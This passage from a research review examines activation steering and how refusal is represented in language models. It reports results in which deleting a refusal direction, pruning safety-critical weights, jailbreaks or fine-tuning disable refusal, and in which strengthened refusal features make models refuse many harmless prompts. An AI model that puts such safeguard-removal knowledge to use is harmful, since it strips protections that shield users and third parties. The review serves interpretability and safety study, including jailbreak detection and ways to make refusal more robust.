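Ong and colleagues built a forecast along these lines, using only answers that the models wrote without steering. For each behavior j, they trained a linear probe, pⱼ, to predict its score from activations four or five layers after the point where they would add a direction. They also fitted a matrix, W, that predicts those later activations from the earlier ones. The predicted effect of adding direction vᵢ on behavior j is

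pⱼ · (Wvᵢ)

The matrix estimates what the added direction becomes by the later layer, and the probe measures how much of the other behavior the result contains.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for directions left out of the fit. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and guessing would give about 0. The researchers included only the 37 to 46 behaviors per model that the probes could detect reliably.

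| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe alone | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe and matrix | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the known effects of the most similar direction | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The full forecast beat cosine in all three models but stayed far below the limit. Copying from a similar direction worked even better, but it requires first measuring the side effects of many other directions.

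For the tenth of effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease in 68, 78 and 71% of cases, depending on the model. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. Cosine did nearly as well as the forecast, at 66, 75 and 67%, and the differences could be due to chance. On this measure, the main advantage of the probes is that they also cover behaviors that have no working steering direction.

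When an effect was among the largest tenth both in the forecast and in reality, the predicted sign was right at least 90% of the time. But the forecast's largest tenth included only about a fifth of the effects that were actually among the largest tenth.

The behavior being measured explained 34 to 49% of the variation in effect size, while the choice of direction explained 5 to 15%. Ranking behaviors by how much other directions had changed them identified the largest effects better than the forecast did. Some behaviors therefore seem easy to disturb whatever the intervention. If abilities differ in the same way, a loss on one test may reflect how fragile that ability is as much as how it relates to refusal.

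Most of the forecast's error came from the probes. Replacing the matrix's estimate of the change in activations with the measured change improved the forecast noticeably only in Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers also replaced the probes with reading directions fitted to the measured effects of other steering directions, the rank correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70.

That version requires steering the model first, so it cannot forecast side effects. But it is still good evidence that many side effects are a roughly linear function of the changed activation. Apparently, the direction that best identifies a behavior in ordinary text often differs from the one that determines how steering affects that behavior.

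All these scores depend on a language model's judgment. A second model ranked answers very similarly, but one researcher's ratings met the agreement target for only four of the 15 behaviors checked. The 67 behaviors also concern how a model answers, not whether it gets a math problem right, so the forecast has not been shown to predict lost ability.

### Side effects of individual features

A difference in means can pick up unrelated differences between its two sets of prompts. Sparse autoencoders offer another source of directions. As *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) explains, researchers proposed them because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept can involve many neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x in two steps:

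a = σ(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d a + b_d

The list a is longer than x, and σ sets most entries of a to zero. Each entry is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of W_d is that feature's direction. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping few features active.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict which features would have the fewest side effects. The experiment added 300 features, one at a time, in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. It used two measures:

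- Effect stability is how consistently a feature changes the model's next-token scores across texts. For each text, Duan took the cosine between the change in that text and the average change, then averaged the cosines. A feature that always favors the same words has a stability near 1.
- Collateral spread is how many features in a later layer change by more than a small threshold. Duan usually divided this count by the size of the change in the next-token scores, so that a feature with a strong effect wouldn't look worse just for being strong.

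The predictors came from the unsteered model and included how close a feature's direction is to its neighbors, which other features are active at the same time, and how strongly the direction directly affects next-token scores. Together, they predicted the number of changed features with a rank correlation of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia, 0.38 in Gemma and 0.63 in Llama.

If crowding causes side effects, features with close neighbors should have more side effects. In GPT-2 small, closeness to neighbors was the best single predictor of collateral spread, with a correlation of 0.47, but in Pythia and Llama the best predictor was the direct effect on next-token scores. This gives some support for crowding as a cause in one small, old model, but not as a general cause.

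Duan also used the predictions to select features and tested those features on new texts. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be cleanest were more stable and had less collateral spread than those predicted to be messiest. In Llama, they had 26% less collateral spread but were no more stable. However, a change in later features isn't necessarily damage, because steering can only work by changing something later in the model.

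### Strengthening a refusal feature

An early experiment found that strengthening a refusal feature can greatly reduce a model's capabilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini model safer by finding a feature that increased refusal and holding its strength at a fixed high value. The table gives the results in percent. The refusal rates come from WildGuard, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes attempts to trick the model.

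| Version | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Autoencoder, no steering | – | – | 66.5 | 66.3 | 85.7 |
| Feature held at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature held at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |

An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the originals with its reconstructions could lower scores even without steering. This replacement alone lowered MMLU by only 2.3 points, and the other two scores rose. Compared with the unsteered autoencoder, holding the feature at 12 lowered MMLU by another 30.5 points and GSM8K by 50.1.

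The steered model shouldn't have suffered even the small reconstruction loss, because the researchers added the reconstruction error back. If the feature's normal strength is aᵢ, its direction is dᵢ and the researchers hold it at c, the result is

x' = x + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

The reconstruction cancels out, and the intervention is equivalent to adding the feature's direction. Almost all of the loss must therefore come from steering.

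O'Brien and colleagues found that the steered model's scores fell in every broad category of MMLU. They found no refusals on the benchmarks, so refusal doesn't explain the drop. The model had started to choose option C far more often than the other options, which suggests a general disruption of its answers.

In the researchers' control experiment, strengthening a feature for Western philosophy could lower scores even more than strengthening refusal features, and the model generated the claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Large losses therefore seem to come from strengthening features this way, not from refusal in particular. This counts against the possibility, raised by the researchers, that refusal features are deeply entangled with general ability.

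Later work has focused on choosing better features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes features that mainly reflect the input from features that affect the output, and argues that earlier results were poor because researchers chose the wrong features. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that autoencoder features can outperform simple steering methods. *REINS* (2026), which uses O'Brien and colleagues' method as a baseline, argues that editing a single feature is too small a change because the refusal signal is spread across layers.

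In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a selected feature made Qwen3 4B refuse 95% of unsafe prompts in one test set and 93% in another. Steering with a random feature brought refusal close to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, which the paper attributes to indiscriminate disruption. A drop in refusal therefore does not by itself show that an intervention targeted refusal.

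### How side effects grow with strength

O'Brien and colleagues also strengthened refusal features in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the results, in percent, for the feature that better preserved the model's abilities.

| Feature strength | Harmful prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not steered | 59.8 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
| 2.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
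| 3 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 84.5 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

At a strength of 1, refusal rose by almost 8 points while GSM8K improved by 5. Between strengths of 2 and 3, refusal rose by less than 6 points and GSM8K fell by almost 70. MMLU declined much more gradually, possibly because the model had to write out its working on GSM8K, which gave errors more chances to accumulate.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B by adding directions for 50 targets, including personality traits, writing styles, harmful tendencies and public figures. As they increased the strength, the target behavior peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded, while the coherence of the answers and their relevance to the question fell throughout.

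Steering's success also depended on the kind of behavior. For expressing personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100, while prompting the same model scored 87.9. For imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that adding a direction can change a model's general disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a person. The distance between a behavior's positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (correlation of −0.05).

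The broadest comparison of methods is Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. It covers 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, that make two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. The evaluation has eleven measures of side effects:

- fluency and relevance to the user's instruction
- knowledge, language understanding, math and the following of precise instructions
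- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- vulnerability to jailbreaks and refusal of harmless requests

Yang and colleagues calculate the average side effect by expressing the loss on each of the eleven measures as a share of its possible range, then averaging those shares. One of the most effective methods learns a direction and adjusts its strength for each token. It raised expression of the concept by 1.2 to 1.3 points on a two-point scale, with an average side effect of 11 to 12%.

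Side effects generally grew as the concept became more prominent. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by another language model also caused more side effects on average. The researchers tested this result with a million random sets of weights for the measures. It held in over 99.8% of them, and in about 90% when they favored weights concentrated on a few measures. Methods that don't train the direction on its effects, a group that includes sparse autoencoders, did worse overall.

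Steering at low strengths sometimes improved other scores. In Gemma 2 2B, small additions of some directions raised MMLU, and reversing those directions removed the gain or turned it into a loss. A simple model of this pattern is

change in score ≈ bs − cs²

where s is the strength, which is negative for a reversed direction, and b and c are constants. Suppose b = 2 and c = 1. The score then rises by 0.75 at a strength of 0.5 and falls by 1.25 at −0.5. At a strength of 3, it falls by 3.

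The bs part changes sign when the direction is reversed, which would make sense if the direction overlapped with something the test depends on. The cs² part does harm either way, as pushing activations outside their normal range would. Testing the direction both ways at several strengths could help separate these two causes. Most of the effects Ong and colleagues measured were close to linear, which suggests that the bs part dominates while text remains coherent. A linear forecast would probably miss a sudden collapse like the one on GSM8K.

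### Which results apply to deletion?

Adding a direction shifts every activation by the same amount, while deleting it shifts each one by its own component along the direction. A forecast for deletion therefore needs to know how large that component is on the prompts that matter. For deletion at a single layer, Ong and colleagues' formula would become

predicted change = −(r̂·x) × pⱼ · (Wr̂)

The predicted effect of deleting a direction can change sign between prompts. If pⱼ · (Wr̂) is 0.2, deletion lowers the predicted score by 1 on a prompt whose component along r̂ is 5, but raises it by 1 on a prompt whose component is −5. So even if adding a refusal direction hurts arithmetic, deleting it could help, hurt or do nothing.

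Deletion can't be made stronger in the same way either, because it removes only what is already there. This may be why holding Phi-3 Mini's refusal feature at 12 lowered its GSM8K score by 47 points, while deleting the refusal direction lowered the score by less than a point in most of Arditi and colleagues' models. The models and directions also differed, so the comparison doesn't prove this. But heavy losses from strengthening refusal are not evidence that deleting it should also cause them.

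Deleting directions for other behaviors can also have side effects, as Siu and colleagues found in *SteeringSafety* when they deleted directions for bias and invented facts. Researchers could test whether the forecasts also apply to deletion by training probes for correct arithmetic on the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues edited, then using the adapted formula to rank the expected losses. A useful forecast would single out Qwen 7B before anyone deleted its refusal direction.

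## What does the damage show about how safety is represented?

The damage alone shows little about how a model represents safety. Deleting a refusal direction can hurt an ability that the model stores separately from refusal and spare one that shares storage with refusal. Experiments that study refusal directly are more informative. They suggest that recognizing a harmful request is partly separate from deciding to refuse it, and that the decision depends on several interacting mechanisms, even though deleting one direction usually disables refusal.

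### Controls that separate the explanations

The four explanations for damage make different predictions, so each has a control that can help distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | Prediction | Control | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded representations | Most directions overlap with something useful | Move activations equally far along a random direction | Similar damage |
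| Impure direction | Unrelated features in the estimate cause the damage | Delete a cleaned direction that suppresses refusal equally well | Less damage |
| Crude deletion | Zero is an abnormal value for the component | Use affine ablation at the same layers | Less damage |
| Shared machinery | The ability uses some of refusal's computation | Test related functions, such as rejecting false premises | Damage concentrated there, even after the other corrections |

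The random-direction control tests only for general crowding. If the refusal direction overlaps strongly with one important feature, removing a random direction will do no damage, even though overlap causes the damage from removing the refusal direction.

Correcting an impure direction can also make the deletion less crude. A cleaned direction may do less damage because ordinary prompts have a smaller component along it, which makes zero a less abnormal value. Testing the cleaned direction and affine ablation separately and together would help distinguish the two effects. Suppose an edit lowers a math score by 6 points, but only by 4 with a cleaned direction and by 3 with affine ablation. If the corrections fix separate problems, using both should reduce the loss to about 1 point. If the loss stays at 3, cleaning the direction probably helped only by making zero less abnormal.

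No experiment described here applied all four controls to the same damaged model. The best evidence comes from TruthfulQA, where a learned direction reduced the loss but did not eliminate it.

### Why damage and storage can come apart

Damage doesn't prove shared storage, because an impure direction or an abnormal zero can disrupt an ability that has nothing to do with refusal.

The absence of damage doesn't prove separate storage either. Deleting the direction can't affect a test if the model's activations on the prompts have no component along it. The model may also have a backup copy of a feature. Suppose it stores an arithmetic feature in two places, one of them along the refusal direction, and a later layer uses whichever copy is stronger. After the deletion, the layer uses the remaining copy and the score stays the same. Short tests can also miss damage, as the larger losses in reasoning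 models suggest.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space that control refusal. They call such a region a concept cone. It contains every direction of the form

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λᵢ below zero and at least one above it

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of the plane between b₁ and b₂. Every direction in a concept cone must meet the conditions they set for their single learned direction: it must cause refusal when added and suppress it when deleted, with little effect on harmless prompts.

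The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They checked each cone by deleting 256 directions sampled from it. As they added dimensions, more of the sampled directions failed to suppress refusal well. This happened with fewer dimensions in smaller Qwen models, possibly because larger models have more room for distinct directions. The residual stream has 5,120 dimensions in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion-parameter one.

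These cones can be consistent with Arditi and colleagues' finding that deleting one direction is enough to stop refusals, because a behavior that needs several signals can fail when it loses one. Suppose a model refuses when three perpendicular signals add up to more than 8, and a harmful request produces a strength of 3 in each. The total is 9, so the model refuses. Deleting any one signal lowers the total to 6, and the model complies. A researcher who found only one of the signals could easily conclude that it was the only refusal direction.

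Every other direction in this cone works too. Deleting the direction halfway between b₁ and b₂ removes both of those signals, leaving a total of 3. The direction halfway between b₁ and −b₂ lies outside the cone, and deleting it does nothing because the request has no component along it. This is why the definition excludes negative coefficients.

Real cones may contain less variety than they seem to. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all their directions toward the same example answers, which they had generated by steering with the difference in means. They note that this may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found were.

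### Perpendicular directions can still interact

Deleting one direction can change the component along a perpendicular direction in later layers, even though it leaves that component unchanged at first. Suppose an activation has a component of 6 along v and 2 along r, and the next layer adds half of the v component to the r component. The component along r becomes 2 + 3 = 5. If v is deleted first, the layer adds nothing and the component along r stays at 2.

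Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then measured how strongly activations on 128 harmful prompts aligned with each direction at every layer. Deleting either direction reduced the activations' alignment with the other in later layers.

The overlap formula therefore gives only part of an edit's effect. It covers what a later layer reads directly from the edited activation, but not what intermediate layers compute from that activation. Refusal and arithmetic could share machinery even if their directions don't overlap. Removing a refusal direction perpendicular to every arithmetic feature could still damage arithmetic if some layer used that direction to compute one of those features.

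Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x without μ, λ)

cos(x, μ) = cos(x without λ, μ)

Here x is the activation in a normal run, and "x without μ" is the activation at the same layer when the model runs with μ deleted throughout. The comparison therefore includes indirect effects from earlier layers.

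Deleting one direction almost always changes an activation's cosine with another, because deletion shortens the activation. If an activation has length 20, with components of 6 along μ and 4 along λ, deleting μ raises its cosine with λ from 0.20 to 0.21 without changing the component along λ. The researchers therefore looked for pairs of directions where deleting either one changed the cosine with the other as little as possible.

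A search for refusal directions independent of the difference in means and of one another found several. Deleting any one of them suppressed refusal more than deleting a random vector did, although the directions found later had weaker effects.

In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of the independent directions at once suppressed refusal further, and deleting four or more suppressed it more than deleting the difference in means did. Deleting several difference-in-means directions from different layers produced no such gain, so the number of deletions alone doesn't explain the result. This is good evidence that refusal in this model has more than one mechanism.

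The researchers measured only whether refusal directions were independent of each other, and only at the last token of harmful prompts. A similar test of a refusal direction and an arithmetic direction on math problems would be more relevant to the loss of unrelated capabilities.

Distinct directions can also have nearly the same effect on refusal, so a simple effect on behavior does not imply a simple representation. Joad and colleagues added each of 11 refusal directions and found nearly the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. They could also closely reconstruct each direction from a small set of autoencoder features associated with refusal, with average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97, so the directions may be different mixtures of largely the same features.

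### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

The small overlap between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 suggests that a model could lose its tendency to refuse and still represent a request as harmful. But harmfulness does seem to influence refusal, because models refused harmless requests when Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the activations. Subtracting the direction from activations on a harmful request made a model answer "No" when asked whether the request could cause harm.

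The harmfulness signal often remains when a model fails to refuse a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training, suppressed the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. Further training that taught models to accept harmful requests also left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

The surviving signal is useful for detecting jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from it and tested it against Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to identify unsafe content. On jailbreaks that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

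Deleting a direction differs from both jailbreaking and further training. Deletion would directly remove very little of the harmfulness signal in Llama 2, but its effects on later layers could weaken the signal further. Even if the signal survives, the edited model may not use it when answering.

The separation may be cleaner in some models than in others. In Siu and colleagues' tests, removing refusal harmed moral judgment in Llama 3.1 8B much more than in Qwen 2.5 7B. In Llama, either the edit also disrupted a representation used for moral judgment, or the deleted direction contained more than refusal.

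Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This would be consistent with several detectors, each for a different kind of harm, feeding into a shared decision to refuse. If so, deleting a direction involved in that decision would affect refusals in every category, even if all the detectors still worked.

### Looking for safety in the weights

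In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for the weights responsible for safety in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight by how much it mattered for refusing harmful requests and, separately, for following ordinary instructions. They then removed weights that scored high only for refusal.

Removing less than 3% of the weights this way made the 7-billion-parameter model comply with nearly all harmful requests. Its average accuracy on six general tests was 58% before the edit and stayed above 50% afterward, so it may have fallen by several points.

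The damage was much worse when Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered most for safety, including those that also mattered for ordinary instructions. Accuracy fell to about 35% with that edit, and to 38% when they instead removed a single direction from the output of each weight matrix. The second edit has the same form as directional ablation, but it removes the direction that accounts for most of the matrix's output while the model writes refusals. They conclude that the parts of a model most important for safety may also be crucial for its general abilities.

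But the choice of u could explain much of this loss. A difference in means subtracts what harmful and harmless prompts have in common, whereas u comes from refusals alone, so it probably captures whatever components are large in the activations for all text, including those for basic grammar. The result therefore shows the importance of contrasting safety with other behavior, but not that refusal is inseparable from general ability.

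Freezing the safety-critical weights did little to preserve the model's safety during further training. After training on 100 ordinary instructions, the model with no weights frozen complied with 94% of harmful requests. Freezing the roughly two-thirds of weights most important for safety reduced this only to 89%. Wei and colleagues suggest that further training creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

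### Safety updates and useful updates overlap

Another way to look for safety in the weights is to compare the changes made by different kinds of training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) did this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and found the directions in which the weights had changed most. They then trained the safety-trained model further, on either math problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

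About the same share of the change from training lay along these directions whether the training was harmful or on math. If the directions were specific to safety, they should have mattered more for harmful training. The part of the change along them also improved math more than an equally large part along random directions did, and it made the model more harmful too. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect along these directions, and that they are not where the model represents safety.

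The researchers also tried to reduce the harmfulness of an update trained on 80% math and 20% harmful answers. Removing the part of the update along the safety directions lowered both harmfulness and math accuracy. It reduced harmfulness about as much as removing random directions did, but lowered math accuracy more.

To compare whole sets of directions, the researchers used a measure of overlap:

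overlap = (sum of squared cosines between the two sets) / (number of directions in the smaller set)

Each set consists of perpendicular directions, so the measure is 0 if the two sets are perpendicular to each other and 1 if one contains the other. For the standard safety-trained models, the updates from math and from harmful answers overlapped most. The safety update and the harmful update, which change safety in opposite ways, overlapped less.

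Ponkshe and colleagues found similar overlap in activations. Math prompts and harmful prompts shared many of their dominant directions, and two sets of harmful prompts sometimes overlapped less with each other than with the math prompts. But high overlap doesn't rule out a separable refusal direction. If two sets of prompts each have 100 dominant directions and share all but one, their overlap is 99/100, yet an unshared direction could still control refusal.

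### Do different datasets find the same safety region?

If safety has a fixed location in the weights, researchers should find the same location whichever examples of harmful requests they use. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four published methods and ten datasets. For each method, the paper divides the number of weights or neurons identified with all ten datasets by the number identified with at least one.

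Agreement was mostly between 0.28 and 0.72, but it was only 0.01 for one combination of method and model. The fourth method, which looks for whole layers, could not identify consistent regions at all. Excluding parts that also mattered for ordinary instructions lowered agreement further, in one case from 0.29 to 0.18.

These figures may understate the agreement between datasets, because the measure becomes stricter with each dataset added. Suppose each of ten datasets yields 100 weights, of which 90 are common to all ten and 10 are unique to that dataset. The score is 90/(90 + 10×10), or 0.47, even though any two datasets share 90 of their 100 weights. For ten regions of equal size, a score of 0.28 could mean that anywhere from about 30% to 80% of each region is common to all ten.

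Li and colleagues suggest that their results could mean there is no fixed safety region, its boundary is blurred, or other neurons take over when part of it is unavailable. They also found that datasets about similar kinds of harm tended to identify similar weights, although this relationship was weak for the method that selects neurons.

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern while making models refuse more by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one of a matrix's outputs. In Qwen3 8B, the rows chosen for hate and crime overlapped considerably, as did those for medical and legal requests, but the first pair shared few rows with the second. Like Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness directions, this suggests that models organize safety partly by type of harm.

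Eswar and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which rows of weights to zero. The two sets shared only 3 to 6% of their combined rows, yet zeroing either one increased refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of hateful and criminal requests rose to between 82 and 95%, compared with only about 27% when the same number of random rows were zeroed in the same layers. Changing one set of weights can therefore be enough to change refusal, even if changing other sets would also work and the model doesn't need that set to refuse.

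These edits also lowered GSM8K scores by 22 to 34 percentage points. Eswar and colleagues report only refusal rates for the matched random rows, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from changing refusal and how much from zeroing that many rows.

### Why directions can separate when weights do not

The same weights can write to several directions. Suppose one neuron activates on both harmful requests and math problems, and each time writes to both the refusal direction and a perpendicular arithmetic direction. Removing the neuron would impair both behaviors, whereas deleting the refusal direction would remove only the neuron's contribution to refusal.

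Training can change math ability and refusal through the same neuron. If math training makes the neuron respond twice as strongly, it also doubles what the neuron adds to refusal. Weight updates for math and safety can therefore overlap heavily even if their activation directions are perpendicular.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) describes a case like this, in which training a model to reason better makes it less safe. Earlier work had traced the problem to shared neurons, because deactivating neurons important for safety also made reasoning worse. But the directions for reasoning and safety were nearly perpendicular, with an average overlap of about 0.13 in size after a correction for the uneven spread of activations. An uncorrected overlap of that size would mean that deleting the safety direction removes less than 2% of a pure reasoning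 signal.

The overlap was consistently negative, so better reasoning came with a small shift away from safety. Training can repeat this shift many times, which may be another reason safety and ability look more entangled in studies of training than in studies of ablation, where the direction is deleted only once.

### A thin layer or several shared mechanisms?

These results may mean that safety training adds a thin layer of refusal to a model that can already recognize harm. That would explain why deleting one direction removes most refusals but leaves most abilities intact, and why the harmfulness signal remains after refusal is gone.

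The other reading is that safety consists of several mechanisms, some of them shared with ordinary judgment. This fits the independent refusal directions, the links between refusal and abstention, and the TruthfulQA loss that remains when a better direction is removed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that also fits. The prompts on which a model's safety fails depend more on its particular pretraining run than on its pretraining data or the random seed of its safety training.

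The two readings are compatible if they describe different stages. Recognizing harm may draw on many parts of a model, while the decision to refuse may be easy to disrupt. The evidence for a thin layer is strongest for that decision and weaker for safety as a whole, which also includes judging what is harmful and noticing when a question assumes something false.

If the decision to refuse is a thin layer, training a model to refuse more often won't necessarily make refusal harder to remove. A developer who runs the model could still use the harmfulness signal to detect dangerous requests after refusal fails, but anyone who downloads the model could leave the detector out. *HARC* (2026) tries to strengthen refusal itself by training models to couple their harmfulness and refusal directions more closely. It reports better safety with no loss of general ability.

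If a model uses the same components for safety and ordinary judgment, protecting one direction or a small set of weights won't be enough to keep it safe. Harmless training could also weaken safety by accident, because it changes weights that both depend on. This overlap might mean that deliberately removing safety does more damage to other abilities, but the measured losses are too small to serve as a safeguard. Most chat models lose little ability, and reasoning models that lose more can still be very capable.

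Several mechanisms make refusal robust only if each can trigger it alone. In the example with three signals of strength 3, refusal required a total above 8, so losing any one signal disabled it. With a threshold of 2, the model would still refuse after losing two signals, but it would also refuse any harmless request that set off a single signal by mistake.
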